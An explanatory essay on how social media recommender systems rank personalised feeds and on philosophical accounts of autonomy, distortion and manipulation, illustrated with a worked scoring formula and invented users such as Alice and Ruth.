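# Manipulation and Distorting Influence in Recommender Systems and Personalised Feeds: How They Threaten Autonomy

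## How a personalised feed is ranked, and what personal autonomy means

A recommender system is software that chooses which items from a large stock to show a given user, and in what order. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube, Netflix, Spotify and Amazon all rely on recommender systems. On social media, the system produces a feed, which is a continuing list of posts, videos or adverts assembled for one user. The feed is personalised because the system orders items by an estimate of how that user will respond to them, so two people who open the same app at the same moment will usually see different things.

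Feeds need ranking software because people post far more than anyone can read. But this software also influences what billions of people read and come to care about, and some philosophers think that this threatens personal autonomy, which means governing one's own life by reasons and motives that are one's own. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) sets out Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum's charge that platforms exert a hidden influence that exploits their users' weak points. Brown accepts part of this criticism but argues that feeds can also help people understand themselves. The dispute is hard to settle partly because a recommender system typically selects, orders and times what other people have said, without asserting anything itself.

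### The four stages of ranking

Platforms keep much of their ranking software secret, but its outline is well known. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, reconstructed it from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. They found four recurring stages: moderation, candidate generation, ranking (scoring) and re-ranking.

During moderation, automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, such as pirated films, nudity or false health advice, and mark some others to be ranked lower later. This stage is usually the same for every user, while the other stages depend on who the user is.

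Candidate generation narrows the available items to a number that a slower, more accurate model can handle. A platform can have billions of items, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), and Thorburn and colleagues say that about 500 remain after this step. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the code that X published in 2025 and found that about 1,700 remain there. Some candidates come from accounts that the user follows. The documentation for a later code release (X, 2026) describes how the system finds the others. One model turns the user's history of likes, replies and other actions into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. The user never sees a post that matches poorly, even if the slower model would have scored it highly.

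In some newer systems, a language model generates the candidates. A few of these systems show the model's first suggestions directly to the user. More commonly, as Chen, Yang and colleagues report in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026), the model still passes a hundred to more than a thousand candidates to a separate ranker.

Next, a machine-learning model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely the user is to like, comment on or share a post, and how long they will look at it. Engineers call all these reactions engagement. Roughly, the model works from how similar people reacted to similar posts. A formula called the value model combines the predictions into one score, and the system sorts the posts by it. The predictions depend only partly on the post, because they also reflect the person viewing it. In *Baseline and Incremental*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a rank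 correlation of 0.69 on Instagram between the predicted chance of a like and the viewer's own past rate of liking. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put cases in exactly the same order.

The model on X scores each post independently of the other candidates, so posts about one political row can fill the top of the list. Re-ranking breaks up such runs. Instagram's Explore page lowers the score of successive posts from one author, and YouTube has experimented with limiting the number of similar videos in any stretch of the list. The motive is at least partly commercial. The Knight-Georgetown Institute points out that a monotonous feed may hold users' attention better in the short term but drive them off the platform in the long run. The final step is to insert adverts among the posts, usually from a different recommender system.

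### A scoring formula worked on two posts

Thorburn and colleagues illustrate the value model with a formula that Brown quotes. Pr(like) stands for the predicted probability that the user will like the post, and dwell time is the time the user spends looking at it:

Value = 1 · Pr(like) + 3 · Pr(comment) + 10 · Pr(share) + 4 · (expected dwell time) − 6 · Pr(fake account) − 7 · Pr(low-quality news) − 10 · Pr(clickbait)

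The first four terms reward engagement. The last three are penalties, and because of terms like these no real platform ranks for engagement alone.

Suppose the system has to order two posts for one user, a bicycle repair tutorial and a quarrel between two celebrities. The predictions in the table are invented, and dwell time is in arbitrary units. Neither post receives a penalty, so the last three terms are zero.

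| Term | Weight | Tutorial, prediction | Tutorial, points | Quarrel, prediction | Quarrel, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Share | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 1.0 | 4.00 | 1.1 | 4.40 |
| Score | | | 4.26 | | 5.21 |

The quarrel goes on top. The tutorial is twice as likely to get a like, but a like counts for little here. Of the quarrel's lead of 0.95, longer viewing supplies 0.40, comments and shares supply 0.30 each, and the likes take back 0.05. Now suppose that this user, on reflection, would much rather see the tutorial. That changes none of the numbers, because no term in the formula stands for it. (How often clicks and wants come apart in practice is a further, empirical matter.)

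Small changes can also reverse the order. If a classifier gave the quarrel a 10 per cent chance of being clickbait, its score would drop from 5.21 to 4.21 and the tutorial would rank higher. The tutorial would also rank higher if the quarrel, but not the tutorial, came from an account that the user does not follow and the platform multiplied the scores of such posts by 0.75, the default in the code that Bekavac and Mayer read. The quarrel's score would then be about 3.91.

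The ranking therefore depends heavily on the weights and multipliers, and outsiders know little about them. In the documentation for X's 2023 release, a reply had 27 times the weight of a like, or 150 times if the post's author engaged with the reply, according to an analysis that Bekavac and Mayer cite. In the 2025 code, they found 30 weights, all with a default of zero, and the values X uses are not public. X says only that likes, reposts and shares count for a post and that blocks, mutes and reports count against it. Chen, Wang and colleagues explain that Instagram uses an automated procedure to tune its weights in live tests against a few headline metrics, rather than having people set each one.

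The formula simplifies in other ways too. Facebook has varied the weights from user to user, Instagram multiplies some groups of terms together, and the default model in X's 2025 code predicts fifteen kinds of engagement, while the formula includes only four. Readers therefore cannot use it to work out how a real platform would order the two posts. But the Instagram engineers and X still describe the same basic structure in 2026, a weighted combination of predicted behaviour.

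### What personal autonomy means

John Christman's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003, revised 2025) describes autonomy as the capacity to be one's own person and to live by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own, and that are "not the product of manipulative or distorting external forces". This is personal autonomy, which can concern any part of a life, from choosing a career to choosing what to watch in the evening. It differs from moral autonomy, the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself, which is an idea from Immanuel Kant.

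Autonomy in this sense also differs from freedom, because it concerns whether a person's desires are her own and not whether anything stops her from acting on them. A person whose phone has died is not free to scroll. If she scrolls until two in the morning and hates it, she is free to scroll but lacks autonomy over that habit. She may still be autonomous in the rest of her life, as Christman says of smokers who cannot control their smoking.

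Accounts of autonomy usually require competence and authenticity. Competence covers rational thought and self-control, along with freedom from debilitating illness and systematic self-deception. A man who signs for a loan while very drunk lacks competence, whatever his values are. Authenticity requires that the desires and values a person acts on be in some sense her own, and the usual test is whether she can reflect on them and endorse them. Brown imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She does the work properly, and nothing is wrong with her reasoning or self-control, but she truly wants to be a painter and does not endorse the desire that keeps her in the law. Philosophers dispute nearly every detail of these conditions. *Autonomy, ethical* (Reath, 1998) describes one dispute, over whether any values will do so long as the person accepts them on her own.

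Christman also separates basic autonomy, the minimal status of a responsible adult who can speak for herself, from an ideal of autonomy that few people, if any, attain. Scrolling a feed is unlikely to strip ordinary adults of basic autonomy, since they can still sign contracts, vote and answer for what they do. A narrower and more plausible charge is that a feed leaves some of a person's beliefs, wants or habits less her own than they would otherwise have been.

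### Reasons, motives and desires about desires

If autonomy is living by one's own reasons and motives, it helps to know what a reason is. Philosophers use the word in more than one way, and Maria Alvarez and Jonathan Way set out the usual distinctions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016). A normative reason is a fact that really counts in favour of doing something. For example, the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, but the fact that it will embarrass someone in the room is a reason not to, and may be the stronger reason.

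A motivating reason is the consideration for which a person acts, whether or not it is a good one. If a corrupt finance minister taxes sugary drinks because the tax will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, the company's profit is her motivating reason, though it doesn't justify the tax. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it, but not her reason for acting. Motivating reasons can also rest on mistakes. Someone who carries an umbrella all day because she misread the forecast acts sensibly enough, even though there will be no rain to justify carrying it.

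Alvarez and Way add that some reasons explain an action without counting in its favour or motivating the person who acts. Such reasons are easy to overlook, and they are common in feeds. For example, a user might sign an online petition to save the town library. The normative reason to sign is that the library will otherwise close and people need it. She may be motivated by exactly that, or by a wish to look public-spirited in front of her friends. She also signed partly because the petition was at the top of her feed at lunchtime, though its position didn't count in favour of signing and she didn't have it in mind when she signed.

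A first-order desire is for a thing or activity, such as a cigarette or another ten minutes of videos. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires, such as wanting not to want to keep scrolling. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt built an influential account of authenticity on this distinction. His standard example is the unwilling addict, who wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. On Frankfurt's view, people act autonomously when they act on desires they wholeheartedly want to be moved by. A closely related idea is the endorsed preference, which a person still accepts after informed reflection. The user in the worked example may have an endorsed preference for the bicycle tutorial, even though the quarrel will hold her attention a tenth longer.

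### Why influence alone cannot be the loss

Everyone's reasons come partly from the outside world. People learn what is worth wanting from parents, friends and teachers, and they think it over in a language that other people made. Christman reports that critics have used this point to argue against the whole ideal of autonomy. No one could be autonomous if it meant stepping back from every attachment at once and choosing afresh. The reply he finds most powerful is that autonomy requires only piecemeal reflection, the ability to question particular commitments when the occasion arises. In his view, a feature that a person cannot change, such as her native language, takes away her autonomy only if she feels deeply alienated from it.

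Brown goes further and argues that recommendations partly make people who they are. A mother whose son is set on becoming an oncologist asks him how he would feel about breaking bad news to patients several times a month. She is influencing him, and she may be doing him a great service. In one version of the lawyer's story, she starts wanting to paint only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in the law. A feed can have this effect too. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series about lesbian and bisexual characters. Brown cautions that users cannot see why a system recommended something, so they may draw the wrong conclusion about themselves. But House took the suggestions as a prompt to think, and it is hard to see what autonomy she lost.

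The colleague's question influenced the lawyer but seems to have increased her autonomy, so influence is not in itself a loss of autonomy. An objection to a feed therefore cannot rest only on the fact that it changed what somebody read, believed or wanted. There must also be a fault in how the change came about. Christman's definition uses the words "manipulative" and "distorting" for such faults, and both need explaining.

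## When an outside influence distorts a person's reasons and motives

Distortion, roughly, is an outside influence that makes a person respond worse to her reasons or act against her settled commitments. It is hard to say which influences do this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction threaten self-government but disagree about why. Some focus on the person's attitude to her own desires, some on how those desires came about, and others on whether she can recognise real reasons.

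### Desires that a person endorses

Under Frankfurt's test, a person's autonomy depends only on whether she now wholeheartedly wants to be moved by the desire she acts on. Neither the source of the desire nor its object matters. On a strict version of this view, even an addict who cannot resist the drug is autonomous if he has no objection to his addiction.

Frankfurt's account fits the user who scrolls until two in the morning and hates it. It fits less well when the influence has also reached the user's higher-order desires. A brainwasher could plant both a desire and the approval of it. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, borrows a more ordinary example from Thomas Hill, of a wife who willingly puts her husband's wishes before her own because she was raised to. A feed might do something similar. After two years of watching videos about rising at five and working until midnight,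 a user might want to live like that and also want to want it. Her desires would then agree at both levels, so Frankfurt's account would give no ground for complaint.

If we ask whether a person endorses her own endorsement of a desire, the same question comes up one level higher. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt tried to stop this regress by appealing to a person's decisive commitments, and later to her satisfaction with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance. That may end the regress, but it doesn't help with desires planted by an outside influence, since a thorough enough influence would also remove the restlessness.

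### How the desire came about

Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, kept the idea of endorsement but added a condition on how it comes about. He held that a person is autonomous only if she identifies with the influences that motivate her and this identification meets certain procedural constraints. He called this condition "procedural independence". Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes the requirement that no influence make the process of identification "in some way alien to the individual". Coercion and manipulation are the usual examples of such influences.

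John Christman turned the idea into a test. Mele (2020) quotes its first condition in *History and Personal Autonomy*. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to that process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. The test also requires that her reflection be free of distorting factors.

The test suits feeds because people rarely notice a desire forming while they scroll. Suppose the early riser learns from a log that, on nights when she had been looking at job adverts, the system moved the five o'clock videos up her feed because people with similar histories had watched them to the end. If she doesn't mind, that suggests the desire is her own, whereas saying she would have switched the system off suggests it isn't.

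The main objection to historical accounts is that they are circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is very hard to separate reasoning that supports autonomy from reasoning that undermines it without already relying on the idea of autonomy. Christman's condition cannot explain what distortion is if it requires reflection free of "distorting factors". Another problem is that the videos helped to form the woman who reads the log, so her shrug may itself be one of their effects. People can also resent how a desire was formed without disowning the desire. A swimmer can hate the way her coach bullied her and still regard her love of swimming as entirely her own.

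The log therefore provides evidence of distortion rather than a definition of it. If people regularly want to be rid of a desire once they learn how it arose, something probably went wrong.

### Being able to respond to real reasons

Susan Wolf argues, as do John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, that a person governs herself only if her motives respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what she does. This offers a way out of the circle, because a distorting influence can then be defined as one that makes her less sensitive to the reasons there are. If the early riser is ill from exhaustion and her doctor's warning doesn't change what she wants, her wholehearted approval of the routine is not enough to show that she governs herself.

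In *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, Knutzen (2020) defends accounts of this kind against "formal" ones, which refer only to the structure of a person's attitudes or the procedure that produced them. He thinks formal accounts draw an arbitrary line by treating facts, but not values, as important for autonomy.

Fischer and Ravizza require a pattern of recognising reasons that, in the words quoted in the notes of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "is understandable by some appropriate external observer". But when someone spends an evening on a feed, it isn't obvious who that observer would be or whose reasons count. If a ministry or a platform takes the job, it may decide that a man who enjoys celebrity gossip lacks autonomy because there is no good reason to enjoy it. Knutzen acknowledges that formal accounts attract philosophers partly because they seem to avoid such paternalism,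 though he argues that the fear of it is exaggerated.

Being wrong about one's reasons is also different from failing to govern oneself. Othello kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful. Iago's lies complicate the example, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Othello would still be answerable for the killing if his own jealousy or vanity had made him incapable of seeing the truth. On this view, a person can badly misjudge what she has reason to do and still be the author of her actions.

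Christman and Alfred Mele have developed a more modest approach, in which the test is whether the person can assess her motives against her other beliefs and desires. Most of the standards are then her own. Disputes about values can still arise, but many cases involving feeds don't depend on them. If an advert falsely claims that a concert has almost sold out, we don't need a theory of the good life to see that the buyer's reason for hurrying doesn't exist.

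### Graff's two conditions

Graff's first condition for autonomy is that a person be able, often enough, to act for motivating reasons that are also normative reasons. He tries to stay neutral on whether normative reasons depend on what she would want after rational deliberation, as Bernard Williams held, or apply regardless of what she wants, as Derek Parfit held.

He also requires coherence, meaning that a person's decisions must fit her wider commitments, projects and life plans often enough. The idea comes from Joseph Raz, who called the autonomous person a "(part) author of his own life". Raz observed that people often have sufficient reason to do any of several things. On a free evening Alice, Graff's invented social media user, could reasonably study French or go dancing. Once she decides to learn French, however, her reasons to study on later evenings gain importance. On Raz's view,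 people create some of their reasons by committing themselves. If Alice only ever followed whatever good reason was closest at hand, she would be responding to reasons but would hardly be the author of her life.

One worry about coherence is that people can govern themselves perfectly well while acting out of character or dropping a plan they have held for years. Graff mostly accommodates this. He allows that commitments can vary and change, and that a person can knowingly revoke one. One evening out makes almost no difference, because he is concerned with a pattern of choices over time. The word "knowingly" is important here, since a user may find it hard to tell whether she dropped her plan or merely drifted away from it.

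An influence can damage either condition by wearing down a person's competence or by creating conditions in which even a competent person will probably fail. That gives Graff four cells:

| | Responsiveness to reasons | Coherence with commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Weakening the ability to recognise and weigh reasons, such as telling truth from falsehood | Weakening the ability to form projects and keep to them, for example by eroding self-esteem |
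| Conditions | Presenting things that are not reasons as if they were, through falsehoods or misleading framing | Strongly tempting her to act for reasons that do not fit her projects, for example by playing on a passing mood |

Graff admits that the borders between the cells are somewhat artificial.

### Alice and the concert ticket

Alice has decided to spend some of her free evenings learning French. One evening she opens Sharely, a fictional social media site, and sees photo after photo of her friends at parties and clubs. She grows dissatisfied with her evenings at home. Then she sees an advert for a ticket seller, clicks on it, finds a band she vaguely likes, messages her friend Brandon and buys two tickets. Sharely had trained its system to increase viewing time and clicks on adverts. The system placed the photos before the advert because, in its past data, users like Alice tended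 to click on adverts for nights out after seeing such photos, especially in the evening.

Nothing in the feed was false, and going to a concert with a friend is a good thing to do. Graff therefore places the main problem under coherence, in the "conditions" row. The feed put Alice in a mood that made reasons to do with popularity seem weightier than usual, so she found it harder to keep to her plan. Once the mood passes, she may feel that the decision was not really hers. Graff adds that without the insecurity, she might have had no reason to go.

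In another version, Alice's insecurity has nothing to do with Sharely, but the system picks up signs of it from her clicks and cursor movements and shows her the advert at that moment. Exploiting her mood belongs in the same cell as inducing it, because the effect on her plan is the same. Graff cites a Facebook document that *The Australian* reported on in 2017. According to the document, the company could work out when teenagers, some as young as 14, felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook denied using this to target adverts, so the document is evidence that a platform might detect such moods, but not that any platform used them to sell things.

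Suppose Sharely explains the advert by telling Alice that her activity suggests an interest in more active evenings, and she thinks about it and agrees. She is now more clearly responding to a reason, so neither cell under responsiveness applies. Whether a cell under coherence applies depends on her plans for studying French. If she has knowingly given it up or moved it to the mornings, no cell applies. If she still means to study in the evenings and the same thing happens every week, the explanation doesn't change how the case is classified.

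Brandon could also have written first, knowing nothing of Alice's mood, and asked her to come. Her decision might be just as poor, and for the same cause, but Graff uses this version to show that an influence can catch someone at a bad moment without being manipulation. (He would judge platforms for negligently risking their users' autonomy, whatever they intended.)

Alice's case would fall in Graff's other cells if the facts were different. If Sharely showed her a false report that all her friends had bought tickets, it would be presenting a non-reason as a reason, which belongs under responsiveness in the "conditions" row. If months of scrolling left her less able to concentrate or compare her options, they would have damaged her competence to respond to reasons. And if she failed at French so often that she stopped thinking of herself as curious about languages, or stopped trusting her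 own plans, this would have damaged her competence to form projects and keep to them.

Graff thinks this is likely outside the story too, because of how platforms train their systems. The training rewards viewing time and clicks whether or not a post gives the user a good reason, and the system can track moods that most human influencers would miss. He thinks it would be very lucky if the reasons the system made salient matched people's projects. That seems too quick, because a system that ranks by past behaviour will also show French lessons to someone who watches French lessons, so a feed may support a commitment as well as undermine it. Graff says that his examples are illustrations and not comprehensive evidence. He describes the research on social media and self-esteem as somewhat inconclusive, possibly because the effects differ so much from person to person.

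### Knowing what one wants

Alice knows that she wants to learn French, but other people are less sure what they want. Brown's account of authenticity addresses this uncertainty by distinguishing volitional alignment from self-understanding. Volitional alignment is Frankfurt's condition, acting on desires one endorses. Self-understanding means knowing what those desires are, or knowing enough about oneself to form good ones. A person can do well on one and badly on the other. The lawyer who would rather paint needs self-understanding before she can try to align her life with her wishes.

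Brown thinks that feeds can help people understand themselves, though they generally harm alignment because they rely on clicks and viewing time. Besides the journalist Ellie House, he describes Hao, an invented man in his forties. Hao has long known that he is bisexual but gives it little thought after two decades of marriage to a woman. When his feed fills with posts aimed at gay and bisexual people, he starts to wonder how much this part of him matters and wants to explore it.

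The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to people relying on algorithms to learn about their own minds. It would be odd for someone to say they are angry on the grounds that a wristband has detected anger in their voice. Brown replies that Hao and House do not defer to the feed in this way but use it, much as they might use a friend's remark, to raise a question that they then answer for themselves.

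A friend can explain her remark, but users usually get no explanation of why a post appears in their feed. To show what can go wrong, Brown imagines Farah, a Muslim woman who comes from a conservative family but now regards herself as progressive. When her feed shows her a lot of conservative religious content, she concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, gets annoyed with herself, and limits contact with her relatives. But the system may have chosen the posts only because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents.

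Farah acts in line with a commitment she wholeheartedly endorses, so checking only for coherence would not reveal the fault. She acts on a supposed fact about herself that isn't true, so the case belongs under responsiveness to reasons, even though nobody told her anything false. Brown proposes that feeds explain their choices and give users more control, though he concedes that too much control might have prevented discoveries like House's.

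Farah misreads who she is. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, describe how a feed might also change who a user is. A recommender system sorts users into categories with associated tastes. It shows a user more of what matches her category, and her responses strengthen the association. She may come to think of herself as a fan of some kind of music, or a keen follower of some kind of news, when neither had been central to her before.

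They do not treat every such change as a loss. Identity is always unfinished, people are often poor judges of their own preferences, and a feed may sometimes give a user a clearer picture of herself. They worry when a system exploits common mental weaknesses and systematically steers users towards other people's interests instead of following preferences that users would see as central to themselves. The failure to follow those preferences seems to matter most, since a record shop can profit from selling someone an album he will love without reducing his autonomy.

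### Informing, tempting, distracting and pressing

Many influences annoy people or take up an evening without distorting their reasons or motives. If Alice learns from a post that the band is playing on Saturday and that tickets cost twenty euros, she has more facts to weigh. Even if she skips her French that night, she responds better to her reasons because she read the post.

A notification that interrupts her studying of verb tables distracts her for a while. It doesn't change her view of what is worth doing, and she can return to her book afterwards. But if interruptions become so frequent that she can no longer follow a chain of thought, they begin to damage her competence.

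Pressure works by attaching unpleasant consequences to refusal. Friends may sulk if Alice stays at home, or a site may make her watch an advert before it plays the video she came for. She can see her situation accurately and still give in, because refusing now has a real drawback. Such pressure need not distort her reasons, though it may be unfair and may restrict her freedom.

Temptation is hard to classify because Graff's coherence cell describes strong temptation. A photo of a cake tempts a dieter by showing something he would in fact enjoy. If he gives in, most philosophers would call him weak-willed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats weak-willed people as still answerable for what they do. So temptation isn't always distortion. Graff discusses a case from Robert Noggle that helps locate the boundary. An acquaintance describes starving children in Rwanda so vividly that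 Noggle feels sad enough to give their suffering its proper weight, which seems acceptable. Graff then supposes that Noggle has only a limited sum for charity and, after long thought, has decided to give it to the World Wildlife Fund. The acquaintance knows this and describes the children anyway. Their suffering is as good a reason to give as before, but the description now pulls Noggle away from a decision he has already made.

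The difference between temptation and distortion is therefore a matter of degree. It depends on whether the person is drawn by the thing on offer or by a mood that makes it look better than it is, whether the temptation conflicts with something they have already decided, and whether it keeps happening. A single advert for a concert hardly counts as distortion, but a year of them, timed for the evenings when Alice feels worst, probably does.

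### A new taste and a narrowed self-image

Suppose a man first hears fado, the Portuguese song tradition, when his feed plays him some. He now goes to concerts, has started learning the language, and endorses his new taste. He would be unlikely to mind much if he learned that the system had tried fado on him because people with similar histories had stayed to listen. He can explain what he hears in the music, and it has not displaced anything he cared about more. On every account in this section, the taste is his own, even though the platform wanted to keep him listening.

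Now suppose a woman used to sing in a choir, go running and argue about politics. Over three years, her feed has shown her more and more posts about dieting because she lingered on them. She has gradually given up her other interests and now describes herself as someone who watches her weight. When asked whether she wishes she wanted other things, she says no.

On Frankfurt's account, nothing is wrong. Christman's test gives an uncertain result, because she might have resisted three years ago but would not now. Her choices fit her commitments, so they seem to meet even Graff's coherence condition, but they fit only because she has lost the commitments they would have clashed with. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Ensuring the Conditions of Agency*, discuss a similar difficulty with an imagined person who grows up in an insular religious community. Nobody stops this person from leaving,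 and they can act on their values, but their upbringing has limited the lives they can see as possible. Rubel, Castro and Pham warn against drawing conclusions about any real community from the example, and we should be similarly cautious about real users.

A narrow life is not necessarily a distorted one, since a concert violinist may have deliberately given up as much as this woman did. The difference is whether the person can still see reasons to do the things she gave up. If an old friend invites the woman back to the choir, and she remembers what she liked about it, thinks it over and declines, her new self-image may well be her own. If she no longer sees the invitation as something a person like her could accept, the feed has probably damaged her ability to respond to reasons and to form projects, even if she is content.

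## What separates manipulation from persuasion

Distortion of a person's reasons and motives can have any source, but manipulation is something one party does to another. Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes rational persuasion as offering someone reasons she can evaluate, and coercion as limiting her options until the only rational course is the one the coercer wants.

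Much ordinary influence is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. People dress smartly for interviews, tell jokes to win over an audience, and sulk until they get their way. It would be odd to call all of this manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that anyone who did so, and also held that manipulation is always wrong, would have to conclude that rational persuasion is the only legitimate influence. Few people would accept that, so a definition of manipulation has to cover only some of the influence that falls between persuasion and coercion.

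### Six things a feed might do

Suppose that a user called Ruth meets each of the following in her feed.

- Opposing article: Ruth is against her city's plan for a tram line. The feed puts an accurate, well-argued article in favour of the tram at the top.
- One-sided stories: before a referendum on the tram, the feed shows her true stories about trams that succeeded elsewhere and leaves out equally true ones about delays and overspending.
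- Diet advert: the system infers from what Ruth lingers on that she feels bad about her body tonight, and it shows her an advert for a diet plan at that moment. The advert's claims are accurate.
- Autoplay: Ruth means to watch one video and go to bed. The next starts after a visible five-second countdown, and she watches four more.
- Friends' approval: the feed shows her that fourteen friends have added a campaign's badge to their profile pictures. Ruth has doubts about the campaign but expects them to notice if she holds out, so she adds the badge too.
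- Quiet demotion: to reduce enmity between supporters of rival parties, the platform moves insulting posts about either side further down everyone's feed, without telling users.

None of these is coercion, since Ruth can always scroll past or close the app. The opposing article looks like persuasion and the diet advert looks like manipulation, but people will probably disagree about the rest. We assume that platform staff chose each arrangement knowing how it would work. (Most definitions of manipulation require some intention, though Michael Klenk thinks carelessness is enough. This difference matters more when nobody chose the arrangement.) The verdicts on these six cases come from applying the definitions of the philosophers below, who did not judge the cases themselves.

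### Influence that the person cannot see

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weak point in how she decides. The influence is covert if she isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying to work out what was affecting her. The weak point may be a bias that most people share or something particular to her, such as a fear or a shortage of money.

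This definition explains why people feel "played" when they find out they were manipulated. People can allow for an influence only if they know about it, as a buyer can when she knows that the salesman earns a commission. On this definition, manipulation would also threaten self-government, because Ruth cannot reflect on a motive whose source she can't see.

The diet advert fits every part of the definition. Ruth sees the advert, but she doesn't see that the system timed it to her mood. The one-sided stories probably fit too. She cannot see what the feed has left out, and Susser and colleagues list framing among the biases that manipulators exploit. They also list the "bandwagon effect", the tendency to go along with what others have decided. Ruth can see her friends' badges, so their influence is open. It would be partly hidden if the platform had shown her the fourteen friends who joined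 and left out two hundred who hadn't.

The condition about weak points matters for feeds because users can't see the weights behind any ranking. If hiddenness were enough to make an influence manipulative, every post in every feed would be manipulation. The opposing article isn't manipulation because it addresses Ruth's judgement and doesn't exploit a weakness in it.

It is less clear whether quiet demotion is manipulative. Susser and colleagues ask whether a nudge, which steers people by changing how their choices are laid out, is hidden and whether it exploits or corrects a bias. They find it plausibly manipulative to put healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria, though they add that the benefits might justify it. Moving insults to where few people will scroll is much the same technique, so they would probably judge it the same way.

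Open nagging is the strongest counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. A teenager who asks for a new phone every day for a month hides neither the influence nor the aim, yet many people would call this manipulation. Susser and colleagues reply that people who openly tempt others or make them feel guilty are usually trying to hide their strategy and failing. On their view, someone who sees through the attempt has not been manipulated, because she can now take it into account.

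That reply works for a guilt-tripper who pretends not to mind, but the teenager isn't trying to hide anything. Awareness also doesn't always protect people. Noggle (1996) objected in *Manipulative Actions* that a person can know someone is tempting her and still give in. Ruth can see the autoplay countdown, and it still keeps her up. Covertness therefore seems to be a feature of one important kind of manipulation, perhaps the most worrying kind in a feed, but not of all manipulation.

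### Influence that bypasses or perverts reason

Joseph Raz held that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options unchanged but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Many people find it natural to treat manipulation as the opposite of rational persuasion, as this account does. The account also links manipulation directly to Raz's idea that people are part authors of their lives, but it leaves open what counts as perverting a decision.

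On a strict reading, manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning altogether, as hypnosis and subliminal adverts are popularly thought to do. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, cites Alfred Mele's story of a dean who has psychologists brainwash an academic into working harder. Nothing in Ruth's feed comes close to that, since even the diet advert works through her thoughts about her body and what a diet might do for it.

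The strict reading also misses ordinary manipulators who depend on their victims' reasoning. In one of Gorin's examples, a candidate who privately doubts that God exists quotes Scripture to religious voters. The trick works only if the voters infer that he is one of them.

On a looser reading, manipulation means bringing non-rational influences into someone's deliberation. The diet advert, autoplay and the friends' approval then count as manipulation, at least to the extent that they work through mood, inertia and the wish to fit in. So does quiet demotion, because a post's position in a list is no reason to think better or worse of anyone. The one-sided stories are hard to classify because each gives Ruth a proper reason to support the tram, and she may reason well from them, but somebody has skewed the selection.

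The definition now covers too much, though. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet gives most smokers no new information and works through fear and disgust, but it isn't obviously manipulative. The same goes for asking a child how she would feel if somebody took her toys. The best reply is that emotions can be reasonable. Fear is a fitting response to lung cancer, so the photograph may help a smoker appreciate a reason he already had. This reply seems right, but it means we need to know which emotional appeals are reasonable, and the definition was supposed to identify them.

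### Influence that fails to track reasons

Massimo Renzo gives a more exact answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, in order to make them fall short. Someone can fall short by not doing what she has reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. In Renzo's view, the manipulator uses her ability to reason against her rather than bypassing it.

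On Moti Gorin's account, which the encyclopedia also quotes, manipulation "deliberately fails to track reasons". Manipulators choose whatever will move the other person, so if they give a good reason, they give it because it will work rather than because it is good.

In one of Gorin's examples, a man plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. Until then, he gives you sensible advice and sound arguments to win your trust, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Gorin thinks the man was manipulating you, even though you had good reason to trust him throughout.

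Suppose the platform shows Ruth the tram article only because people who change their minds stay longer on the site, and would have shown her a bad article if that had worked equally well. On Gorin's view this might be manipulation. On Renzo's it isn't, because nothing makes Ruth respond worse to her reasons. Renzo's verdict seems better if the question is Ruth's autonomy, since Gorin's objection is to the platform's attitude towards her.

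Both would object to the one-sided stories, because Ruth is trying to weigh up the tram and somebody has withheld half of the relevant considerations. Gorin describes a doctor who doesn't want an elderly patient to have an expensive treatment. He tells her truthfully that 10 per cent of patients don't survive it, knowing that she would insist on having it if he said that 90 per cent do. Renzo's remark about wrong reasons applies to the diet advert. Even if losing weight would be good for Ruth's health, she would be buying the plan because she feels ugly tonight.

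Benevolent manipulation is a problem for Renzo. Gorin imagines a severely depressed patient whose doctor uses the same wording trick to steer her towards the decision that fits her own considered judgement. The trick helps her do what she has reason to do. Gorin still calls it manipulation, though he doesn't think it is wrong. Renzo can answer that the patient does the right thing for the wrong reason, because the wording moved her.

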